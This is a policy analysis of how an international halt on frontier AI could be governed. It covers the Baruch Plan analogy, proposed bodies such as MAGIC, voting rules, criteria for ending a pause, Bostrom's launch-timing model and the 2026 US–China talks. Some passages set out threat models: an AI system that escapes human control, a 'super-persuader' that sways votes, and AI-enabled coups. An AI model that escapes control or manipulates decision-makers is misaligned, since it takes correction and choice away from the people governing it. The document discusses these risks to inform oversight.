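American support was weak too. Many officials were in no hurry to share a weapon they expected to keep to themselves for years. Two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that others could catch up within four years, but one American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better drafting would probably not have saved the plan.

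#### Which lessons carry over

The problem of stages also applies to AI. If a regime began with a full register of China's chips while American companies went on training, China would be in much the same position as the Soviet Union in 1946. Each step therefore has to leave both sides about as secure as before, even if the next step never comes. The staged entry in the November 2025 draft treaty is better in this respect because each country starts by tracking its own chips.

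A fair order of steps may not be enough if the result is lopsided. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A halt at today's level would partly lock in the American lead, because American companies would keep the best models.

A different lesson from Baruch's quarrel over the veto is that although a voting rule can settle where to set a limit on training, it cannot force a great power to obey. Wallace and others pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the remaining members could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, regardless of the voting rules. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was crucial, which left him little room to compromise on it.

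The story is also somewhat encouraging. Giving a UN body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work would normally have sounded absurd, yet it became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. Chesterman likewise thinks that major changes in global institutions require a crisis. It is useful to have a detailed plan ready in case a crisis comes.

Several differences make AI harder to control than nuclear technology. Governments controlled nuclear technology in the 1940s, whereas private companies lead in AI. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), Simon Chesterman adds that nuclear work depends on specific materials that only some countries have, and that atomic bombs are hard to hide. The value of nuclear weapons also levels off once a country can survive an attack and strike back, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. On the other hand, Zaidi and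 Dafoe suggest that a bargain would have been easier in 1946 if the countries had been equally strong, and China is much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union then was in nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan is also a single case, so its failure is weak evidence about the chances of controlling AI internationally.

### What the institutions would do

A regime could assess the science, set rules and check compliance, share access to AI, or develop AI jointly. One institution need not do all of these. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies.

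| Body | Main task | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on | The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC | Little research on advanced AI, and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps check compliance | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Persuading states to join, and keeping standards up to date |
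| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines | The same AI can be useful and dangerous |
| AI Safety Project | Research safety together | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models, and drawing researchers away from those companies |

#### Setting and checking rules

Ho and colleagues expect monitoring to be very difficult between rival great powers, though they think it may be feasible if those powers share an interest in safety. Monitoring is the most important function for a halt, and two more recent proposals try to build it up in steps.

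*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with a short treaty on shared aims and procedures. States would then negotiate separate agreements, called protocols, on particular problems. Climate policy followed this pattern and shows both its appeal and its danger. States agreed on a framework convention in 1992, but the first binding emissions targets took effect only in 2005. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want states to adopt a first protocol, on public safety, as soon as possible.

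That protocol could sort AI into four levels of risk. States would not need to coordinate on low-risk systems. Companies would need a licence for riskier ones, and only a joint international laboratory could build the very risky ones. Nobody could build a system that posed an extreme risk to humanity until there were adequate safeguards. A commission of scientists would estimate the risks and give advice, while a separate council would make the political decisions, including whether to accept a risk. An agency would monitor compliance, and another body would settle disputes.

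A World Internet Conference report, led by a Chinese researcher and a British-based one, proposes building on the UN instead. A new platform with a mandate from the General Assembly would coordinate the UN bodies that already deal with AI, and conventions could gradually add binding duties. Member states would review safety standards regularly. In an emergency they could suspend risky experiments, stop a model from being used and freeze flows of money.

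The report also favours decisions by consensus, which is poorly suited to these emergency powers. A country hosting the dangerous experiment could block action by refusing its consent, so emergencies would need a separate decision rule.

#### Sharing access and wealth

Giving countries access to AI is partly a matter of fairness and partly an incentive. Ho and colleagues suggest that it might persuade countries to accept the rest of a regime, and the World Internet Conference points out that the IAEA combines strict inspections with technical help. But anyone who receives a general-purpose model can also use it for dangerous purposes. Providing access over the internet would reduce this risk, because the provider could withdraw that access.

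Cass-Beggs and colleagues also want to share the income. They mention the "Windfall Clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away profits above a very high level, such as 1% of world output. One percent is now more than $1 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever earned. Like insurance between countries, such a promise is easiest to get before anyone knows who will have to pay, but someone would need the legal power to collect the money.

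#### One project for the whole world

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), written for the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, adopts a more radical proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues. A Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be the only organisation in the world allowed to work on the most advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stay below a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Researchers from all member countries would work in a closed, highly secure facility, and could build more powerful systems only once they and world leaders had strong evidence that doing so was safe.

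MAGIC would also run the emergency system. Regulators would watch for signs of danger, raise an alarm and then halt training or withdraw a model from use. Miotti wants regular drills to measure how long a shutdown takes.

A single project is attractive because it would have no competitors to race against. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose reserving only the very risky systems for a joint laboratory while companies continue with the rest, which would bring part of this benefit. MAGIC would remove more of the competition but concentrate more power. Nobody outside it would have the means to check its work independently, and whoever seized control of it would have no rival.

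Its location would also be a problem, since the host government could take it over. Spreading facilities among countries, as Oppenheimer's group planned for nuclear plants, works less well for AI. Several facilities would mean more places from which to steal the weights, and if the consortium broke up, each host could be left with a copy of the world's most advanced model, so the race would restart from a more dangerous point.

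### What the UN has set up so far

The UN has started with scientific assessment and discussion, the tasks that need the least agreement. General Assembly resolution 79/325, adopted in August 2025, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel's members serve for three years. Their main duty is to write an annual report summarising the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The report should be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. The dialogue brings governments and other groups together once a year, in Geneva in 2026 and in New York in 2027. The 2026 output was therefore only the panel's preliminary report and a first round of discussions.

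Neither body can license a training run, inspect a data centre or order a halt. Their mandate covers only non-military AI, so a race for military advantage is outside it. These limits reflect what governments would accept. The Secretary-General was at first enthusiastic about an international AI agency, but *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that the Global Digital Compact of 2024 did not mention one. Chesterman recalls that there was no appetite or money for an ambitious new institution that year.

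The panel could still help a stronger regime by estimating how fast algorithms are improving. Members voting on a training limit would need that estimate to come from someone other than the companies that want the limit raised.

### One decision under three voting rules

Suppose a regime caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, and an American company asks to use five times that much to train a model for drug discovery. The company says the model will save lives, but some governments suspect it would also be good at many other things. The decision may depend as much on the regime's voting rule as on the evidence.

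The table compares three rules in an imaginary regime of 200 states, of which 50 are rich and 150 are developing countries.

| Rule | Who can block a decision | How fast members could change the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any one state | As slowly as the most reluctant state agrees |
| Weighted voting with an 85% threshold, as in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Any state or group with more than 15% of the votes | Within days, if a standing board decides |
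| Double majority, as in the Montreal Protocol | Any 67 states, or 25 of the rich ones | About a year |

#### Unanimity

If a training run needed every state's permission, any state could block it. China could refuse because it feared that the model would extend the American lead, and a state as small as Tuvalu could also refuse. For a single dangerous training run, this is a cautious rule.

A unanimity rule is much less cautious when members want to lower the cap to keep up with better algorithms. The United States could protect its companies by voting against any reduction. Unanimity favours inaction, which in AI may be the more dangerous course.

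#### Weighted voting

In the IMF, a country's votes depend mainly on how much money it contributes. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the most important ones need 85% of the votes. The United States has about 16.5%, so it can block those decisions alone. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have about 14%, just too little to block them.

An AI regime would have to choose how to weight votes, and that choice would largely decide which countries had a veto. If votes followed computing power, the United States would have almost three-quarters of them. It could block any decision, and it could approve a request from its own company alone if the threshold were 70%, which the IMF uses for some decisions. If votes followed population, India and China would each have more than 17% and could each block a decision that needed 85%, while the United States, with about 4%, could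 not.

Weighted voting can be fast because a small board can act for all the members. Governments with most of the power are also more likely to carry out decisions they could have blocked. But if votes depended on computing power, a country could gain influence over the limits on AI by buying more chips.

#### A double majority

The Montreal Protocol has a special procedure for tightening or relaxing its limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries first try to reach a consensus. If they fail, a change must be supported by two-thirds of the countries that vote, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. If every state in the imaginary regime voted, the American company would need the support of at least 134 states, including at least 26 of the 50 rich ones and 76 of the 150 developing ones.

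Neither the United States nor China could block the request alone. Azerbaijan couldn't either, but it could join with other countries that have no frontier AI to refuse the request. This gives those countries real influence over the decision, which a seat at a UN dialogue does not give them.

The obvious weakness of the double majority is that the United States and China might not accept a rule under which both could be outvoted. One adjustment would be to divide voters into states that host frontier training and states that don't, instead of rich and developing countries. If the United States and China were the only hosts, a majority of hosts would require both, so each would have a veto. With five hosts, three votes would be enough, and either power could be outvoted. The two powers would therefore find the double majority easiest to accept at the beginning, and harder as more countries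 reach the frontier.

The Montreal procedure is unusually fast for a treaty. A proposal has to circulate for six months before the meeting, and an approved change takes effect about six months after official notice, binding every member without any parliament having to ratify it. Reluctant countries also have a reason to compromise because they can be outvoted, and in practice the members have settled these changes by consensus.

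Even this could be slow for AI. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the existing cap would allow training that was three times as effective by the time a lower cap took effect. Members could avoid the delay by agreeing in advance that the cap would fall automatically each year unless they voted to stop it. If they then deadlocked, the rules would tighten instead of loosening.

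The fast procedure also applies only to chemicals already on the Protocol's list. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An amendment on refrigerant gases, agreed in October 2016, took effect in January 2019. By analogy, members of an AI regime might change a training cap within a year but need much longer to extend the rules to research methods or the use of existing models. With threefold progress each year, a delay as long as that of the refrigerant amendment would multiply what a fixed cap allowed by about eleven.

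#### Different rules for starting and stopping

Members can use different rules for different decisions. They could require a double majority to permit a run above the cap, but let a small group of states suspend one that looked dangerous. The state under suspicion would have no vote in its own case, which is roughly what Baruch wanted.

If suspensions were easy to impose, though, countries could use them to harass their rivals. China might suspend every large American project, and the United States every Chinese one. A suspension could therefore expire after a fixed period unless a broader majority renewed it. The World Internet Conference cites the World Health Organization's emergency system as a model, and that system's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the organization extends them. Those recommendations are not binding, however, whereas an AI regime would need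 governments to have already passed laws allowing them to shut down a data centre when ordered to.

### Starting small or starting with everyone

In 1946, ten votes out of twelve were not enough because one of the two missing votes was the Soviet Union's. This is a good argument for starting with the countries a halt needs. In AI there are few of them, they could negotiate faster than 193 states, and the new US–China dialogue already brings together the two most important.

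In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) propose something similar for the international summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. A core group of countries with advanced AI would discuss how to govern it, with the leading companies as members or observers. A larger group would discuss how AI could serve the public. These informal summits had already produced results, including a promise by companies in 2024 to present their risk management plans at the next summit.

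A core group can also grow. Some two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every country eventually joined. Velasco and colleagues attribute part of its success to a clearly defined scope. The protocol also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, which gave outsiders a practical reason to join. Restricting sales of AI chips to non-members could have the same effect.

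The larger group in the summit proposal might never get a say over the most dangerous systems. The core group would select the hosts and set its own agenda, and a country's AI capabilities could be one of the criteria for joining it. Governments would then have a reason to build advanced AI to gain a seat, which a halt is meant to prevent. A small forum can also lose its focus. Chesterman recalls that the 2025 summit in Paris replaced "safety" with "action" in its title, and that many attendees thought it resembled a trade show.

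Starting with all countries avoids some of these problems, because none would have to accept terms that others had already settled. The founders would not have to negotiate again with newcomers, each of whom could demand concessions for joining. Developers would also have no obvious place outside the regime to move to while it was still growing. The UN already has the staff, the meeting rooms and a recognised right to speak for nearly all states. But agreement would take longer and the rules would probably be weaker, because every government would want something taken out.

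Starting with a small group of countries is the better choice for a limit on training, as long as few countries have enough chips to break it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group adopt the safety protocol first, but want it to apply to every country eventually. To help achieve this, the founding treaty could admit any state that accepts inspection, whether or not it has advanced AI, and set a date for all members to renegotiate the voting rules. The founders could also leave the decision to allow superintelligence to the wider membership, since people everywhere have most at stake in that decision and a first agreement to stop does not require it.

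Founders may be slow to keep such promises. In 2010, IMF members agreed to give developing countries a larger share of the votes. The reform needed American approval, which Congress held up for years, and it did not take effect until January 2016.

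## Trade-offs between the power to stop and shared decisions

The power to stop AI development works best when a few people hold it and can use it quickly. Shared decisions take longer and need many people's consent, so states that want both have to give up some of each. For example, a regime that needs five years to adjust its members' votes cannot also stop a dangerous training run within days.

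### Speed against inclusion

Any party whose consent is required can delay a decision. Scher and colleagues therefore put an Executive Council in charge of their draft treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. They want as many countries as possible to join the treaty, but only a few to be able to change its terms. If a discovery made the training cap too high, two governments could agree to lower it sooner than two hundred could.

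Fast decisions can also be bad ones, and Bostrom and colleagues warn against ill-conceived rules rushed through in haste.

Their desideratum of "speed and decisiveness" allows for this, because states could meet it either by learning to decide and act worldwide very quickly or by slowing AI development until ordinary decision-making is fast enough. Suppose an inclusive body needs three years to settle whether and how to build superintelligence, and superintelligence is one year away. The body could finish its work in one year, or someone could delay development by two. If someone delays development, stabilisation becomes a means to a global regime, because it gives states time to build one.

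Someone still has to order the delay before the inclusive body is ready, but this is a smaller decision than allowing a launch. A council that stops development for six months does not decide who may build superintelligence later, whereas nobody can reverse a launch that goes wrong. It is therefore reasonable for a few governments to hold the power to stop development and for many to share the power to restart it.

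The delay may be too short, though. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The refrigerant amendment to the Montreal Protocol took longer than that just to enter into force.

Governments may also lose interest once the danger seems less pressing. The powers that control the halt would have little reason to hurry towards a regime in which others could outvote them, so a temporary council could become permanent, without wider participation.

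### Protection against abuse

A body that can stop AI everywhere could use that power to stay in charge. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom warns that global governance could create a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured a world government, that government might never let anyone try an alternative, so people could not find out that a better system existed.

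AI could make such a government harder to remove. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated security and surveillance could let rulers govern without the support of the public or a wider elite. Halting AI development at today's level would not prevent this, because governments could keep using the systems they already have.

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse parts of their draft, including central control of AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers. They think the present course is much worse because, if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys orders, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a strong argument against letting the race continue, but a weaker defence of a very long halt, because the risk of capture accumulates. If there were a 1% chance each year that someone would capture the body overseeing the halt, the total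 risk would be about 5% over five years and 26% over thirty.

One safeguard is to divide control so that nobody can use the power alone. Suppose five officials each hold a key. Each has a 90% chance of responding in time to a real emergency and a 10% chance of going along with an abuse.

| Keys needed | Chance that a justified halt goes ahead | Chance that an abusive halt goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
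| Any one | More than 99.9% | 41% |
| Any three | 99% | 0.9% |
| All five | 59% | 0.001% |

Three keys look far better than one or five only if the officials who hold them act independently, which they would not do in a coup. Bostrom notes that at one point during the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, its leaders held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Keys held by rival states would be harder to collect, but rivals are also more likely to refuse a justified request.

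A narrow mandate limits what a captured body could do. The body might be allowed to inspect and stop large AI projects, but have no army, no power to tax and no advanced AI of its own. But technology may force the mandate to grow. Scher and colleagues expect that the research restrictions they propose may eventually have to cover other approaches to AI. If superintelligence became possible on home computers, a mandate to prevent it would give the body a reason to watch people's homes. Members could insist on approving each new power separately, which would protect well against abuse but delay the body's response to changes in the technology.

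If the body's powers have an expiry date, they lapse unless members renew them. This limits how long an abuse can last, but frequent votes can also end a halt that is still necessary. If a halt must be renewed every year for ten years, and each vote has a 90% chance of passing, the chance of passing all ten is 35%. With two votes, one every five years, the chance is 81%.

An expiry date is also of little use if the body can ignore it, so members need to be able to withdraw their money, inspectors and data centres. They could do this with a body that only polices other people's computers, but hardly with a consortium like MAGIC, which would have the only advanced AI in the world.

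### Restraint against the benefits of AI

About 62 million people die every year. Superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing, so a halt could mean that a great many people die who would otherwise have lived. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how much risk would be worth taking to get superintelligence sooner. He thinks building it is more like risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make.

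#### How long to wait

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average. If a launch succeeds, everyone's death rate falls at once to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. Let x be the chance of failure. Launching now is then better than never launching if:

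(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Both figures are well above the 10% risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable.

Nobody has to choose between now and never, however, and waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer. The best delay depends on how risky a launch would be today and how much safety research reduces that risk each year. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

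| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Rearranging Bostrom's formula shows where these delays come from. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (0.025), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (0.0007), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk (about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year). The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

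(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If each year of research cuts the risk of killing everyone by a tenth, the gain and loss from delaying the launch another year are equal when the risk is about 19%. The research would reduce that risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die during the year who would have survived had the launch gone ahead. A long delay is best only when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

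Some of the results depend heavily on the assumptions. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay in the table is zero. It becomes 29 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. It returns to zero if life after the launch is also twice as good, and moderate risk aversion then raises it to 4.4 years. Bostrom says that such changes do not overturn his basic result. This is fair if research halves the risk every year, since the best delay then stays below five years in every version, but not if progress is very slow.

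Bostrom assumes a burst of safety progress once developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then study it directly. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If such a system existed today and had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the best pause would be 1.3 years. If it were five years away, the best course, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to reach it immediately if possible and then still pause for 1.3 years.

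#### Who and what the calculation leaves out

At Bostrom's rates, a pause of 1.3 years would reduce a 50% risk only to about 26%. A launch that dangerous looks acceptable largely because the calculation gives no weight to future generations. Suppose instead that the aim is for humanity to survive, and that other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, a figure invented for illustration. If research reduced the risk from AI by 10% a year, the best time to launch would be when that risk had fallen to about 0.9%. Starting from 50%, that would take about 38 years instead of 9.4.

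Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) also weighs the risk from AI against other dangers to humanity. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble, and he worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Bostrom had planned to cover the interests of future generations, and he says that anyone choosing the best date overall would have to consider them.

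Another weak assumption is that death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. Bostrom points out, when discussing AI just short of superintelligence, that new treatments usually need clinical trials and then years to reach everyone. Superintelligence might shorten those steps, but any remaining delay makes an early launch less valuable. Good anti-ageing drugs developed without superintelligence would also make it less valuable, because people would be more likely to survive the wait. Bostrom suggests that if age-related decline were about to slow by 90%, launching in 50 years might make sense.

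In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65, so his objection is partly about people alive today, and about how large and close the danger is.

#### A late pause still needs the power to stop

Bostrom's conclusion is more open to stabilisation than it first appears. A leading company could in principle pause alone once it had a system ready to launch, but he notes that the leaders are only months apart, too short a lead for a pause of 1.3 years. He suggests that if the United States and China were level, they could both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. They would need a stabilisation option ready at exactly the right moment.

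Bostrom disagrees with Scher and colleagues mainly about when to use the power to stop. They want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Bostrom would stop later, because a month spent studying the real system may teach researchers more than a month studying weaker ones.

Both points are sound, but stopping too late is a much worse mistake than stopping too early. Stopping a year too early wastes some research time and loses lives that superintelligence might have saved, but stopping even a day too late could mean losing control of AI for good. This is a reason to stop earlier than Bostrom's model implies, though not necessarily to stop for decades.

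#### Unused compute

A halt could also make the restart more dangerous. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving while training is restricted, AI could advance explosively once the restrictions end. Suppose compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's example, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After three years, developers would have 64 times the compute and could use it 27 times as efficiently, so they could train models as if they had about 1,700 times the original compute. Without a halt, they would have reached the same point gradually, and people would have had time to adapt to each new generation of AI.

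The restart could be gradual, though. If governments raised the training cap tenfold each year, developers would need more than three years to use up the extra capacity. The build-up is therefore most dangerous if an agreement suddenly collapses, which was Forethought's worry about Plan A.

States could also prevent most of the build-up. If research on better algorithms stopped and compute only doubled in three years, developers would be twice as capable instead of 1,700 times as capable. But this would take strict limits on chip production and research, which would also hinder lawful work. A broad halt is safer to end than a narrow one, but more disruptive while it lasts.

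### When a halt should end

Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might greatly reduce the risk, but prefer a halt with no fixed end, which leaders could lift early. A fixed date would give companies a reason to wait out the halt instead of helping to solve the safety problem.

Bostrom doubts that leaders would end a pause, which could turn into a permanent ban without anyone having chosen one. Each time a launch date arrives, people may decide to postpone it. This could happen even if nobody was being inconsistent, because officials who are neither very old nor very ill can wait a few decades, and their successors will then be in the same position. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this. He is more worried about a single dominant power or an international body with broad discretion over timing, and a global regime could be such a body.

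Clear criteria would reduce that discretion. Tens of thousands of people signed the 2025 statement in the table, a call for a ban on superintelligence.

| Condition for ending a halt | Who would judge it | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Nobody needs to | AI may still be dangerous |
| Passing safety tests | Testers with access to the system | The tests may miss moderate risks |
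| A years-long record of solving safety problems, agreement that the methods work, controls on misuse, and a development project under global monitoring (Scher and colleagues) | Scientists and governments | One unmet condition prolongs the halt |
| Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support (the 2025 statement) | Scientists and the public | People may disagree about how to measure either |

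Requiring more conditions before a restart makes a reckless one less likely, but it also lowers the chance of restarting at all. If four independent conditions each had an 80% chance of being met within twenty years, the chance of meeting all four would be 41%.

Scientific consensus may be the hardest condition to meet. It might mean, for example, that nine in ten AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. In the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% put it at 10% or more. A majority could therefore support going ahead long before there is a consensus.

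Safety tests are easier to apply, but they may not be precise enough. In Bostrom's model, a system's probability of failing each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. If that risk stayed the same between tests, a system with an 80% risk would have less than a 1% chance of passing three tests. The chance would be 51% at a 20% risk and 73% at a 10% risk. Three tests would therefore almost always fail a system with an 80% risk, but they would do little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

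In the model, even these crude tests work better than a fixed date. In one scenario they lengthen the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raise the risk slightly. It is therefore more useful to decide in advance how to respond to evidence than to set a date, as long as leaders follow the evidence.

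Who decides when to end a halt matters as much as the criteria they use. Companies that would profit from a restart should not judge alone whether it is safe, and neither should the officials who enforce the halt, since they would lose their powers when it ended. Scientists can estimate the risk, but members have to decide whether to accept it, and no decision will suit everyone. On Bostrom's assumptions, the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A committee of healthy officials from rich countries could easily give too little weight to those who would benefit from launching earlier.

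Advanced AI might also influence the people voting on whether to restart. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into accepting almost any deal. With such a system in existence, a vote to restart would prove little unless the voters had trustworthy AI advisers of their own. Stopping before anyone has built a system that persuasive is another advantage of stopping early.

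A halt may also have to end before any of these conditions is met. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might fear a secret project so much that they consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Criteria for a safe restart would be little help then, because leaders would no longer be choosing between restarting and a working halt.

### Three test cases

The cases below compare three simplified arrangements. In a council, the United States and China can together order a halt for everyone. In a worldwide regime, a broad majority of states must approve any halt, exemption or restart. In a fixed-term pause, the leading powers agree to stop for a year, and the pause ends unless they all renew it.

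| Case | Council | Worldwide regime | Fixed-term pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A danger discovered with weeks to act | Best | Too slow | Only if the powers agree in time |
| A coalition that exempts itself | Worst | Best | Limits how long others are bound |
| Members who can never agree to restart | Either power can block | Worst | Best |

#### A danger discovered with weeks to act

Suppose researchers discover that a published method would let anyone with 1,000 H100s train a system that escapes human control, and they expect someone to try it within six weeks. The council would do best, provided it had prepared the equipment and the legal orders, because it could shut down data centres in both countries within days while putting pressure on other governments. A worldwide regime that required six months' notice before a vote, as the Montreal Protocol does, could not vote in time. Rivals who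 had to negotiate a fixed-term pause from nothing would probably run out of time too. A dominant state could decide faster than any of them, but no such state exists.

The council would still need help from other governments. Many countries could have a cluster of 1,000 H100s, and a cluster that size is hard to find without the local government's cooperation. Governments that had no part in the decision may ask for proof before they seize anyone's computers, and explaining the danger could spread the method behind it. A worldwide regime would be better at carrying out a search, although it would be worse at ordering one.

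#### A coalition that exempts itself

Suppose the United States and China enforce a halt everywhere but exempt their own military laboratories, saying the work is for defence and for research into safe AI. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could put more emphasis on destructive uses, reduce democratic oversight and raise the risk of a coup that uses AI. The exemption would also give the two countries a growing lead, and the halt would protect their monopoly by preventing everyone else from catching up.

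A council is the worst arrangement here, because the states that grant the exemption are the ones that benefit from it. A fixed-term pause is somewhat better, since any leading power left out of the exemption could refuse to renew it, but the exempt project might succeed before the year is over.

The worldwide regime does best, because other members could reject the exemption and send inspectors to the laboratories. Their votes would matter only if some of them could retaliate when ignored. The Dutch government, for example, could hold up exports of the lithography machines that chip factories need, while Azerbaijan has nothing comparable to withhold. Even the Dutch could not switch off the chips the coalition already had. The regime would therefore work much better if its members refused the exemption at the start, while the two powers still needed their help to enforce the halt.

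#### A regime whose members can never agree to restart

Suppose that after fifteen years the safety tests go well and most scientists think superintelligence is safe enough to build. Some members still oppose it because they fear the American lead, and others because they want a larger share of the benefits. No proposal gets the majority it needs, while people keep dying of diseases that superintelligence might cure.

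The worldwide regime does worst in this case. A rule that automatically lowered its training cap whenever members failed to agree would be meant to keep up with better algorithms, but it would make the deadlock even more restrictive. The council has fewer members to persuade, but either power could refuse indefinitely. The fixed-term pause does best because it ends by itself. A pause by a single leading company has the same advantage because it loses its purpose once a competitor catches up.

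But if the tests had gone badly and the members were just as divided, the fixed-term pause would still end, and development would restart while it was dangerous.

Combining the arrangements helps with the first two cases. If the council's emergency halts lapsed after six months unless the worldwide membership renewed them, the system would be fast enough for most emergencies, and a self-serving coalition could impose a halt for only six months. This would not solve the third case, because a deadlock must either extend the halt or end it. Extending it can make a temporary measure permanent, while ending it can let a few stubborn members restart the race.

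One compromise would be to let the training cap rise by one small step each year if there is a deadlock, unless the latest system has failed its safety tests. People would then get some of the benefits of more advanced AI, and inspectors could look for trouble after each step. This is safe only if danger also increases in small steps. If one step led to an intelligence explosion, there might be no time to stop before the next step.

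## Forces that push states toward or away from restraint

Governments will set up one of these arrangements only if they want it enough to make sacrifices for it. By late November 2026 the American and Chinese governments were discussing the dangers of AI with each other, but neither had publicly offered to slow down.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

Donald Trump argued for racing in September by saying "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). He said much the same in November after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). By then his administration had renamed AI "super intelligence", or SI, so its "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China covers AI in general, including today's chatbots.

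Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of these talks. In June he said that America's biggest risk on AI is China getting ahead (Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November he also argued that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, and that Americans are therefore safest if their own companies stay at the frontier.

A better AI model probably helps defenders find weaknesses in their software before attackers do, but it doesn't protect against losing control of the model itself. A Chinese official could also make the same argument for China. In the payoff models, a government that fears defeat more than disaster races regardless of what its rival does, and Bessent talks like a member of such a government. But negotiators gain by sounding willing to race, so his public remarks are weak evidence of what he would accept.

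#### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have nevertheless begun to talk again. A two-year freeze followed their previous dialogue on AI safety in May 2024, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina. Trump and Xi agreed to start again in Beijing in May 2026, and met twice more that autumn.

| What they announced | What remained open |
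|---|---|
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (May and September) | Whether it will lead to any obligations |
| A channel for warning each other of AI incidents (September) | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
| An exchange of methods for testing models before release (expected in November) | Whether failing a test would have consequences |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI (November) | Which decisions it covers, and how anyone would check |

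As of September, nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for the U.S.-China channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel was still not working in mid-November, and the two sides relied on direct contact between senior officials (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

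The military understanding is even less firm. Bessent described it in a television interview, but it is not in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An officer who approves whatever a machine recommends is still "involved", and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think-tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines in this way unless the limits are clear.

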